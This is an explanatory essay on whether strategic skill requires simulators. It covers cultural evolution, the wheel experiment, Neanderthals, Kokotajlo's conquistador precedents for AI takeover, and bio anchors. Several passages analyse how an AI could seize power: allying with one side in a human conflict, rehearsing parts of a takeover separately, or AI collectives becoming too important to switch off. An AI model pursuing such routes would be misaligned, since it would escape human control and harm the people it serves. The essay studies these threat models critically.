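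AI systems might also achieve the cooperation that Patel considers important. One reader replied to Patel's essay by imagining thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model working towards the same goals. Human groups have to combine people with different abilities, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. A single model could perhaps combine a physicist's understanding of nature with a politician's understanding of people, and its copies would have less reason to quarrel over who was in charge.

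Copies of an AI could cooperate more easily, although they would also tend to share the same blind spots. They would not automatically have authority over humans. A general obeys a president because of an election and a constitution, and has no such reason to obey a cleverer stranger. An AI collective would not need that authority where it can do the work itself, as in a fully automated firm, but that is close to what Patel already expects. He and his critic mostly disagree about how such a collective would gain power and whether anyone could stop it.

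An AI strategist would need human approval wherever humans keep the authority. Barak and Edelman compare some long-term strategies to a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has examined a huge tree of possible replies. A chess engine can play such a move because nobody has to agree to it. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company board would accept years of apparent losses without a short explanation of why they were worthwhile. A good track record could make up for the missing explanation, but it would take a long time to build if a strategy needs ten years to show results.

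Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that intelligence helps much with persuasion. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can achieve. The comparison doesn't settle much, because voters and board members, unlike dogs, can follow an argument.

### Bad planning that could be better

The reply also has an everyday version. Anna Salamon, a writer on practical rationality, argued in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) that people often pursue their goals with far worse methods than they could find if they looked. She was responding to another writer's story about a man who wants to be the best comedian in the world and decides to prepare by watching old *Garfield* cartoons. Her own examples include people who spend years training for a career "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing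 salaries, and people who type all day but never learn to use more than two fingers.

According to Salamon, people don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve or how they would know if they had achieved it. They don't gather information about how others have reached the same goal, test several methods while tracking the results, or put most of their effort into the method that works best. Mostly they act from habit, or choose something that feels connected to the goal.

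She compares this to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong. Most ways of pursuing a goal are likewise ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work. She doesn't think a special explanation, such as a fear of success, is needed. Humans, she writes, are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence", and even someone who understands a better method may not feel moved to use it, just as a person can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be afraid to step on it.

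Salamon draws on observations from ordinary life, not experiments, and her examples have no opponent. A general staff, unlike the would-be comedian in her examples, employs people to ask what the goal is and whether the plan is working. This may correct some individual failings, though a staff can also lose sight of its purpose, as Betts points out in his critiques of organisations.

Her essay is often useful for arguing that humans are poor strategists, but it fits poorly with the claim that nobody could be much better. She says she knows people far more strategic than she is, and sees clear ways to become more strategic than they are. Most of her list is also easy to write as a procedure. A machine that followed it every time, without getting bored or embarrassed, would avoid many ordinary mistakes. It is harder to say how much the machine would gain against a capable enemy, partly because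 war and politics give planners so little clear feedback.

### Which claim would damage the argument from human success

The argument's most modest conclusion is that strategic superiority does not require exact simulators. This holds even if humans plan badly, because a poor planner can still be superior to a worse one. But the human example would then show only that mediocre strategic skill can develop without a simulator, and someone could accept that while doubting that superhuman skill can. Bad human planning would also leave room for improvement, which helps the more ambitious conclusion that an AI could be far ahead of people.

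The claim that planning has little to do with who wins is a much more serious objection to the argument, which assumes that humans have won through strategy. If true, it would also weaken the inference from an AI's strategic skill to its dominance, because even a brilliant AI strategist could not expect to gain much power from strategy alone.

However, history could make planning look unimportant even if it isn't. If every army had the same muskets, muskets would never explain who won, but an army with machine guns would still have an enormous advantage. Similarly, if rival governments plan about equally badly, their plans will explain few of their victories, but a much better planner might still beat them all. Evidence that strategy rarely decided past wars is therefore a serious problem for the argument from human success, but only weak evidence about what a far better strategist could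 do.

If nobody could become much better at strategy, the modest conclusion would again hold, since it requires only that humans got as far as they did without a simulator, but the prediction that AI will dominate through superior strategy would fail. The claim that nobody could become much better is hard to reconcile with the complaint that humans plan badly, though. If "badly" means worse than they could, then a better planner is possible. The two claims are compatible only if "badly" means that plans often fail for reasons no planner could have foreseen, and Salamon's two-finger typists are not an example of that.

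The claim that would be most damaging is thus about history, and it may be true of some human victories and false of others. Wolves never planned a campaign against humans, but most empires had to defeat people who could plan about as well as they did.

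## What made humans dominant over other species and over one another

Within about 60,000 years, humans spread from Africa to almost every habitat on land, from rainforest to Arctic ice. No other land vertebrate has so wide a range, and local genetic adaptations explain only a small part of it. It supports the argument from human success only if reasoning and planning made it possible. Researchers have two main accounts, the cognitive niche and the cultural niche. (A species' niche is roughly its way of making a living.)

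### The cognitive niche

The cognitive account explains human dominance mainly by reasoning. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Steven Pinker notes that nearly everything animals eat, apart from fruit, is part of another organism, and that organisms evolve defences against being eaten. Prey evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences over many generations. Humans can find a way round within a lifetime, sometimes within an afternoon, by picturing the situation, imagining what a trap or a fire would do, and trying it. Pinker thinks this gives humans a tremendous advantage, because the prey can respond only by evolving. He adds language and cooperation, which let people pool what they know and hunt as a group, and argues that all these abilities evolved together because each makes the others more useful.

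His example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at the entrance. They fill it with smoke, seal any other exits where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it to make a noise. The others dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first try.

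In Pinker's example, the man with the vine worked out a clever way to reach his goal, and the armadillo couldn't invent a counter-plan. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of their technique from earlier generations and improvised the rest. The cultural account differs from his mainly in how much of human success it credits to inherited technique.

### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat, though they accept that people are probably better at planning than chimpanzees. They attribute human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people build up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

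They ask the reader to imagine being marooned on King William Island, in Arctic Canada in November. The Inuit who lived there wore five layers of footwear and sewed it with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They heated their snow houses with seal fat in stone lamps. To catch a seal, a hunter waited in the dark by a breathing hole, sometimes for hours, watching for a bit of down to move.

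Sir John Franklin's expedition was close to a real-life version of this test. He left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and three years' food, and the ice trapped him off that same island. When food ran short, the crews set out on foot. Franklin and all 128 of his men died, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters on the island, but he had the Netsilik teach him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dogs. He went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

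*The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture by Henrich (2016), gives another case. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior of Australia, and on the way back they ran out of food at Cooper's Creek. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts that the local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then made nardoo flour themselves, apparently without the steps that make it safe, and both died. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha until a search party found him.

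These stories show that intelligence could not replace local knowledge in the time available, but they don't rule out a large role for intelligence. The Netsilik lived in small groups on poor land, so well over a hundred sick men might have starved there even if they had known how to hunt seals. Failed expeditions also make better stories than successful ones. And Amundsen needed some judgement to decide to ask the Netsilik for help, arguably the best strategic decision of his voyage.

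The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is stronger evidence, because these people were living in their home environment. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these tools but could not make them, and their numbers fell. When other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island around 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, they adopted them at once.

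### Why cheap copying is not enough

Boyd and colleagues point out that copying need not make a species more successful, even though it takes less effort than working things out. Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 10 points and the effort of finding it alone subtracts 3, leaving 7. Copiers avoid that effort, so while they are rare they get close to 10 and leave more descendants. As they multiply, more of them copy other copiers, whose information may date from before the environment changed. Copiers keep spreading until only 70% of what they copy still works. They then get 7 points as well, and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

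Culture therefore helps a population only if it also helps people to create new knowledge. It can do this if people experiment when that is easy and copy when it is hard. It also lets each generation start from an improved tool, and small improvements are much easier to find than large ones. Learners can make progress without understanding anything, provided they copy whoever does best. A boy might see that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own and copy its thickness, its taper and the way its sinew is plaited. Only the plaiting makes the bow shoot farther, but he copies it along with the rest.

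This kind of copying works only if people can reliably tell who is doing well. A bow's range is easy to see, but a general may win by luck, so bad habits could spread more easily among armies than among bow-makers.

The cognitive account predicts that some people understand why a technique works and pass that understanding on, while the cultural account predicts that people will use and improve techniques that none of them understands, and will often copy against their own judgement. Boyd and colleagues cite experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some pointless steps. Children copy all the steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. In Fiji, shared taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that are likely to contain toxins, but the women explain the taboos in quite different ways.

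### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, tested the predictions in Lille in an experiment published in 2019. Students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Weights close to the hub let the wheel spin up more easily, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

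The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts and then passed their last two arrangements and speeds to the next person. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Between the first and the fifth person, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible wheel would have taken about 23 seconds. Scores on the prediction test hardly changed, going from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 10.

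In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this made no clear difference to the speed. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse, apparently because they stopped experimenting with the other factor.

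A team in Lyon thought the test was at fault. Each question offered "no difference" as one of three answers, but it was always wrong, so anyone who assumed the three were equally common would lose about a third of the marks. The team repeated the experiment with a new test, and Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that this time understanding rose along with speed.

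Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to how fast people's wheels were. But the theories people wrote did get better over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the experiment trained people to build wheels and then tested them on comparing wheels. They also doubt that educated adults moving sliders on a screen can represent early humans, since the participants had all learned some physics at school.

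The original result is therefore weaker than it first looked, but it still shows that a device can improve a lot while its makers only partly understand how it works. Skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, likewise understand some of the trade-offs in a bow's design and miss others. Partial understanding can still be useful. The anthropologist Olivier Morin told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects, which blind tinkerers would have tried. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture* similarly proposes that technical reasoning lets learners reconstruct a technique instead of copying it blindly.

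Derex himself has since limited what the experiment can show. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) distinguishes improving a known device from using a new physical effect. The wheel has a best arrangement, and once a chain finds it, progress stops. Homing pigeons can make this kind of progress too. Pairs develop shorter routes when experimenters keep replacing the more experienced bird with a novice. Human technology keeps improving because people add new effects. A chimpanzee can bite a stick into a crude spear, but biting can't make it as sharp as a stone flake can, and hardening the point with fire improves it further. People discover some of these effects by accident, but combining them into one working tool usually takes deliberate effort, so reasoning probably matters most at that step.

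The evidence so far suggests that culture stored most of the knowledge people needed to survive, and that individual reasoning helped add to it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over generations, can outdo any single genius. This supports the argument from human success less than it may seem to, because a population can gain a lot of power this way without any of its members being a good strategist.

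### Large animals and Neanderthals

Technology is only indirect evidence of strategy, so it helps to look at the species that humans replaced. Pinker notes that prehistoric people are believed to have driven many large animals extinct whenever they entered a new ecosystem. Australia lost most of its large animals some time after people arrived, and the Americas lost their mammoths and giant ground sloths. Africa's large animals had evolved alongside humans, and far more of them survived, as Pinker's arms race would predict.

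Climate is the main rival explanation. The American extinctions came at the end of the last ice age, when temperatures and vegetation were changing quickly, so the two causes are hard to separate. They are easier to separate on islands. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moa, survived the end of the ice age and then disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers arriving around 1300. On Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, mammoths lived until about 4,000 years ago, long after they had died out on the mainland, so warming alone evidently didn't kill them everywhere. In most places a combination of hunting and climate seems likely, with the balance varying by continent.

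Even where humans caused the extinctions, they did not need to plan them. A population of a million animals that shrinks by 2% a year falls to about 40 after 500 years. Over twenty years, a hunter would see the herds shrink by a third and might blame bad luck. Wiping out one's own food supply is also a poor strategy. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review of theories of human evolution, discusses the idea that the decline of large prey forced people to develop better tools and cooperate more closely. If so, the extinctions were partly a cause of human cleverness.

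The Neanderthals were a more serious rival. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, and they used fire, made good tools and hunted big game. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. Modern humans may not have outlasted them by being cleverer. Archaeologists have found hardly any sign of fighting between the two, and several other causes fit the evidence. The climate was unstable, and Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, some of them badly inbred, that a few bad years could have wiped out. Modern humans also absorbed some of them, and people with ancestry outside Africa still carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

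A tiny difference in birth or death rates would have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals. If Neanderthal numbers fell by 2% a generation, less than 2% of them would be left after 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Warmer clothing, a more varied diet or larger social networks could have given modern humans this advantage. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reports that in laboratory experiments, knowledge accumulates more readily in larger or partly connected groups. Small Neanderthal bands may have lost techniques as the Polar Inuit did, though nobody can now check this. Better planning could also have contributed, but we can explain the record without it.

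### The Spanish conquests

Animals and Neanderthals left no record of their intentions, so the clearest tests of strategy come from conflicts between groups of humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, examines three from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argues against the view that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined, and proposes that a small force with slightly better technology and more cunning or experience can overcome a far larger one. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed.

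Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. On his way inland he made an alliance with Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, then tried to control the Aztec empire by holding its ruler captive. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, gathered more allies and captured Tenochtitlan in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor Atahualpa. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Malacca, although the defenders greatly outnumbered his men.

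The main objection is that Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which Native Americans had no immunity, a point stressed by the geographer Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, and the historian Alfred Crosby. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan before the final siege. An epidemic also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and the war over the succession had only just ended when Pizarro arrived a few years later. One critic told Kokotajlo that disease was the primary cause of the conquests and that a society that has lost 90% of its people barely exists as a society.

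Kokotajlo replied that a 90% loss makes an enemy ten times weaker, so a force that seemed able to defeat 10,000 times its number could defeat only 1,000 times its number, which is still remarkable. He added that Afonso had no help from disease. But neither side should rely on the 90% figure, because the population of Mexico took most of a century to fall by about that much, and Cortés won within two years. The first epidemics immediately killed rulers and commanders, causing confusion that an outsider could exploit. Civil wars have often caused the same kind of confusion without any epidemic.

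Many historians also stress the role of native allies, and the figures in Kokotajlo's post show why. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Aztecs outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to 1, but the two coalitions may have been about equal in size, and Spaniards made up only around 1% of theirs. The Tlaxcalans could have seen the war as a successful campaign against an old enemy, with help from some useful foreigners.

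Cortés's reliance on allies weakens Kokotajlo's claim about small forces but strengthens the case that strategy mattered. Cortés had to find out who hated the Aztecs, win them over and hold the coalition together after a disastrous defeat. Patel's view that power depends on getting many people to cooperate fits Cortés fairly well. The alliance helped the Tlaxcalans against the Aztecs but served them badly in the longer run, because the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

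Some of this skill was itself inherited. Diamond argues that Pizarro modelled the capture of Atahualpa on what Cortés had done in Mexico, while Atahualpa had no report of the Aztecs' fall to warn him. Pizarro could surprise Atahualpa without being cleverer than him because he knew about a trick that had worked before.

Kokotajlo also chose only successful expeditions. He says he picked three cases close together in time and place so that luck or genius would be an unlikely explanation. However, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with some 300 men and much the same weapons, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Narváez found no empire to capture and no ally like Tlaxcala. Together, the expeditions suggest that a small group with a modest lead in technology and experience can sometimes take over a much larger society, provided the society is divided and the group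 finds allies.

### What each account implies for AI

On the cognitive account, a machine that reasoned better than people could look for weak points in human defences, as people did with armadillos. The analogy is limited because prey could respond only by evolving, while human governments can change their plans in a week. To gain a similar advantage, an AI system would have to find new methods of attack faster than people using their own AI tools could counter them.

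If humans became dominant mainly through culture, their advantage came from storing and sharing knowledge. AI systems should be very good at this. Developers can copy everything one system has learned to thousands of others, so the knowledge would not be lost the way kayak building was when an epidemic killed the elders. AI systems can also start from the large part of human culture that has been written down, though a lot of practical skill never is.

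AI systems could still be slow to add to that store of knowledge. The wheel improved because each student could see within half a minute whether a change had worked. AI systems could share a new negotiating tactic instantly, but they would have to try it in real negotiations to learn whether it worked. Copies with the same blind spots would also try fewer methods, and knowledge accumulates better in partly connected groups than in groups where everyone hears everything at once.

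A very capable AI system might need less culture than humans did. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) finds that learning from others helps agents of intermediate ability most, because the least capable give one another no reliable information to copy and the most capable hardly need it. A highly capable AI system could perhaps work out alone what took human societies centuries, at least in fields where reasoning can replace trials.

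The conquests suggest a route to power that requires neither enormous intelligence nor a long accumulation of knowledge. An AI system with a modest lead could ally itself with one side in a human conflict and gain power through that side's victory, without being stronger than everyone else at the start. Its human allies would then face the same problem as the Tlaxcalans, who had to hold a stronger partner to its promises. But Atahualpa fell for the trick partly because no one had told him what had happened in Mexico, whereas news of a first attempt by an AI would reach other governments within hours.

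## Evolution, childhood and recorded history as training for human strategists

Hernán Cortés had never conquered an empire before he landed in Mexico and had no simulator to practise on, but he had been prepared in other ways. Natural selection had been shaping nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before his birth, he had spent more than thirty years dealing with other people, and he came from a country that had fought wars for centuries. A sceptic of the argument from human success can therefore say that human strategists did have a training environment, and that people overlook it because most of the training happened before the strategist was born.

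If so, humans are a weaker counterexample to the simulator objection than they seem. How much weaker depends on what this training could pass on to a living commander and how closely it resembled a simulator.

### What genes, brains and cultures can pass on

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes animals as the product of two nested learning processes. In the outer loop, natural selection changes genes from one generation to the next, with the number of offspring as the reward. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its life. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that animals owe much more to the outer loop than AI researchers tend to assume. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

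Selection favours inborn skill when a problem stays the same, because an animal that hunts well at birth can skip a month of dangerous practice. When the environment changes within a lifetime, learning works better. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. Much of what a general needs to know, such as the location of enemy supply lines, also changes too quickly to be inherited.

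There is also a limit to what genes can hold. The human genome has about three billion letters, which comes to no more than a gigabyte. An adult brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Recording where one connection leads means identifying one neuron among 100 billion, which takes 37 bits. Listing all 10^14 connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes. Genes can hold the whole wiring diagram of a tiny worm with 302 neurons, but not that of a human brain. Zador concludes that the human genome holds rules for building a brain, and he suspects that this bottleneck is useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome have to be fairly general.

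The ratio probably exaggerates the gap between what people inherit and what adults know, because wiring is not the same as knowledge and some wiring may be random or redundant. But genes clearly have no room for knowledge such as the history of Rome. They can give people a head start in learning. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, for example, but they still have to learn which face belongs to whom. An inborn talent for politics would presumably work the same way. A child might be born ready to keep track of friends and rivals without knowing who they will be.

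*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds imitation to the two loops. It compares imitation to pretraining, the stage in which a language model is trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Someone who has copied all they can must go back to trial and error, and most new attempts fail. Imitation lets the few successes outlive the people who found them, which is how cumulative culture starts.

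Culture isn't limited to about a gigabyte, as the genome is, but each person can absorb only a little of it. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. As plain text, that would fill a little over a gigabyte, so by this crude measure eighteen years of language contain about as much information as the whole genome.

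### Counting the computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify this hidden training. Her report, usually known as Biological Anchors, estimated how much computation a developer would need to train an AI that could transform the world, and used the estimate to forecast when that would happen. She used several comparisons with biology, called anchors, as guides. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, and the lifetime anchor is the computation that one human brain performs while growing up.

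For evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 of these ancestors were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP a second. (A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.) Over roughly a billion years, or 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. Her median for the lifetime anchor was about 10^28, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, so on these figures evolution took ten trillion times as much computation as one childhood. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra gave evolution a weight of only 10% in her forecast and the lifetime anchor only 5%.

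Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution includes animals' brains but not their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that the environment would also have to be simulated, which might take more computation than the animals. Cotra had expected the environment to take less, since a video game takes about as much computation as the program playing it. According to one reply to Sempere, adding 40% to her total would provide the computation of a high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. But if every worm needed its own graphics card, the computation required would be about ten million times greater.

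Later work revised other parts of Cotra's report. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* derives an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of her figure, from an estimate of how much energy animals could have used. Her forecast that transformative AI would arrive around the 2050s now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to her underestimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

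These totals are weak evidence about strategy. Almost all of the 10^41 comes from creatures like worms, which look for food and avoid danger but don't form alliances or plan military campaigns. Whatever selection gained from that computation also had to fit into a gigabyte of DNA. The figure is better evidence of how inefficient the search was than of how much strategic training humans inherit.

### A commander's wars and a program's games

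Direct experience of war doesn't add much either. Napoleon, who had more practice than almost any other commander, fought about sixty battles. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, or about 2.7 million for each of Napoleon's battles. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, imitated about 18 years of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year.

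The difference is too large to be explained by Napoleon learning more than one lesson from each battle and reading about earlier campaigns. One explanation for how people succeed with so little practice is that they have already done most of the learning. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay, takes this view and argues that it is unfair to compare an adult with a network that starts from random settings.

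The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple platform game and disguised versions of it, which, for example, replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks or hid which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but they took more than twenty when the researchers masked the main visual cues together, and their exploration became close to random. Most of these changes hardly affected a learning program tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge that ladders are for climbing.

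Patel thinks earlier learning explains only part of the difference. The genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network, so he thinks evolution probably provided good settings and goals for learning that still happens within a lifetime. Developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 200 million for a person. Larger models learn more from each example, but by one published formula even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data. A programmer who already knows several languages can learn another without a hundred teachers, but Patel argues that AI systems still need a great many expert examples for each new skill.

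*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* points out that children learn words alongside sights, sounds and touch, which could add up to as much data as a language model gets. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general, so the amount of sensory data probably doesn't matter that much. In a reply to the essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar point about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in about thirty hours, after eighteen years of doing other things. If existing methods could do the same, he argued, someone would have trained a program in virtual worlds for eighteen years and then given it thirty hours in a car, which would have been much easier than what the self-driving companies did.

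Both sides seem partly right. Human strategists have had a lot of training beyond their own battles, but they also seem to learn more from each experience than current AI systems do. To the extent that they do, the need for millions of games is a feature of today's methods, as proponents of the argument from human success claim.

### No rehearsal for a takeover

*Limits to Learning* makes the much stronger claim that data limits any intelligence, whether it runs on neurons or chips. A Go program could surpass human players within days because self-play provided almost unlimited data, leaving the size of the network as the only practical limit. In most of the real world, data is scarce, and thinking harder about the same data soon stops helping. The essay illustrates this with a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having all the research papers of the next fifty years.

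It applies this to Yudkowsky's example of the Moon landing. The astronauts had trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, and the engineers had enough money to keep failing until they learned how to build rockets. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew almost the whole mission and turned back about 15 kilometres above the surface.

But an AI that wanted to take over the world couldn't rehearse the way Apollo 10 rehearsed the Moon landing. The essay argues that the AI couldn't know how to do something so unprecedented in one attempt, and would have to learn by "trying and conspicuously failing", which would warn everyone else. It couldn't solve this by planning to gather the data in secret, because secrecy on that scale would also need practice. The author worries more about large groups of AI systems that run part of the economy, develop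 their own culture, and gradually become too important to switch off.

This is a good objection to the idea that enough intelligence can replace experience entirely, but it is less convincing as proof that a takeover would have to fail conspicuously first. NASA's simulators were only approximate, because engineers built them from physics and data from unmanned probes before anyone had landed, but they were good enough. An AI might likewise practise parts of a takeover separately, because its owners may ask it to persuade people, run companies and find weaknesses in software anyway. Combining those parts against governments that fight back would still be new, and the AI could not use physics to rehearse it.

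Cortés is a difficult case for both sides, because rehearsal probably helped him but can't fully explain his success. He had lived in the Caribbean for about fifteen years and taken part in the conquest of Cuba, which was a rehearsal of a kind. But Mexico was far larger and better organised than anything he had seen, and he succeeded there at the first attempt, after one terrible defeat. Pánfilo de Narváez had also fought in Cuba, yet his expedition to Florida was a disaster.

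One reader of the essay objected that some people are much better than others at reusing what they have copied, and that intelligence affects how fast a person learns. The author replied that John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, didn't find the Higgs boson, cure his own cancer or put wheels on his suitcase. But few generals have changed strategy as much as von Neumann did by helping to found game theory and design the plutonium bomb.

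### Why evolution was not an exact simulator

The natural world follows its own rules perfectly, so it gave evolution an accurate training environment, but one that lacked nearly everything else that makes a simulator useful.

Evolution's feedback was very noisy because each life produces a single number, the count of surviving offspring, which depends heavily on luck. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation that increases the number of offspring by 1% still has about a 98% chance of dying out. The count of offspring also doesn't show which decisions in a life were good, whereas Ataraxos could estimate after every move whether its chances had improved.

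There was also no way to reset. An extinct lineage can't return to the last ice age and try a different diet, and the survivors face a world that has since changed.

Evolution did not train anyone for modern strategy either. States with organised armies have existed for about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, which is little time for selection to improve a complicated mental skill. Selection also depends on how many children people have rather than on whether they win wars, so a brilliant general who dies childless passes on no genes. Living in small groups may well have selected for judging people, making alliances and spotting lies, because people who did these things badly would have lost food, partners and protection. These skills are the part of the hidden training most relevant to strategy, and they fit what Cortés was good at, but they have less to do with running a supply line or deterring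 a nuclear power.

Childhood resembles a simulator more closely. A child who loses a playground ally by breaking a promise suffers little harm and can try again the next day, and will go through thousands of such episodes before adulthood. But the other children remember, so the child doesn't get a true reset, and the stakes and players are very different from those in a war.

Recorded history lets a reader learn from other people's wars without the danger of fighting in them. But it contains only what people actually did, so nobody can look up what would have happened if Napoleon had stayed out of Russia. History is a fixed collection of data, and another reply to Sempere makes the general point that a learner can test a simulated environment in ways that such a collection doesn't allow, because someone would have had to anticipate every question and store the answer.

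### Whether text can replace experience

Language models have no childhood or ancestors, but developers can give them most of the written record at once. A major dispute in 2025 was whether this record is a good substitute for experience.

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to make it superhuman at the most important ones, and that the supply of good human data is running out. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that a system that never does so will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The same danger applies to strategy, since a model trained only on military writing from before 1914 would probably have strongly recommended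 the infantry attack.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. This shows how far experience can go beyond the human record. But AlphaProof worked with a formal proving system, which checks every step exactly and with little computation. War and politics have no such check, so the example is much better evidence for learning from experience in general than for learning strategy that way.

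Sutton argued again on Patel's podcast that September that a machine should learn as animals do, without first imitating millions of web pages. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't start from scratch either. He points out that a newborn zebra can follow its mother across the savannah within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text instead, which he calls "our crappy evolution". He thinks the resulting model is less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect imitation of the people who wrote the text.

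When Karpathy himself came on the podcast two weeks later, for *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pretraining fills the model with facts but also builds the machinery for solving problems and learning from the current conversation. He suspects the facts can get in the way, because models rely on them too much and do badly when they have to go beyond what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the machinery.

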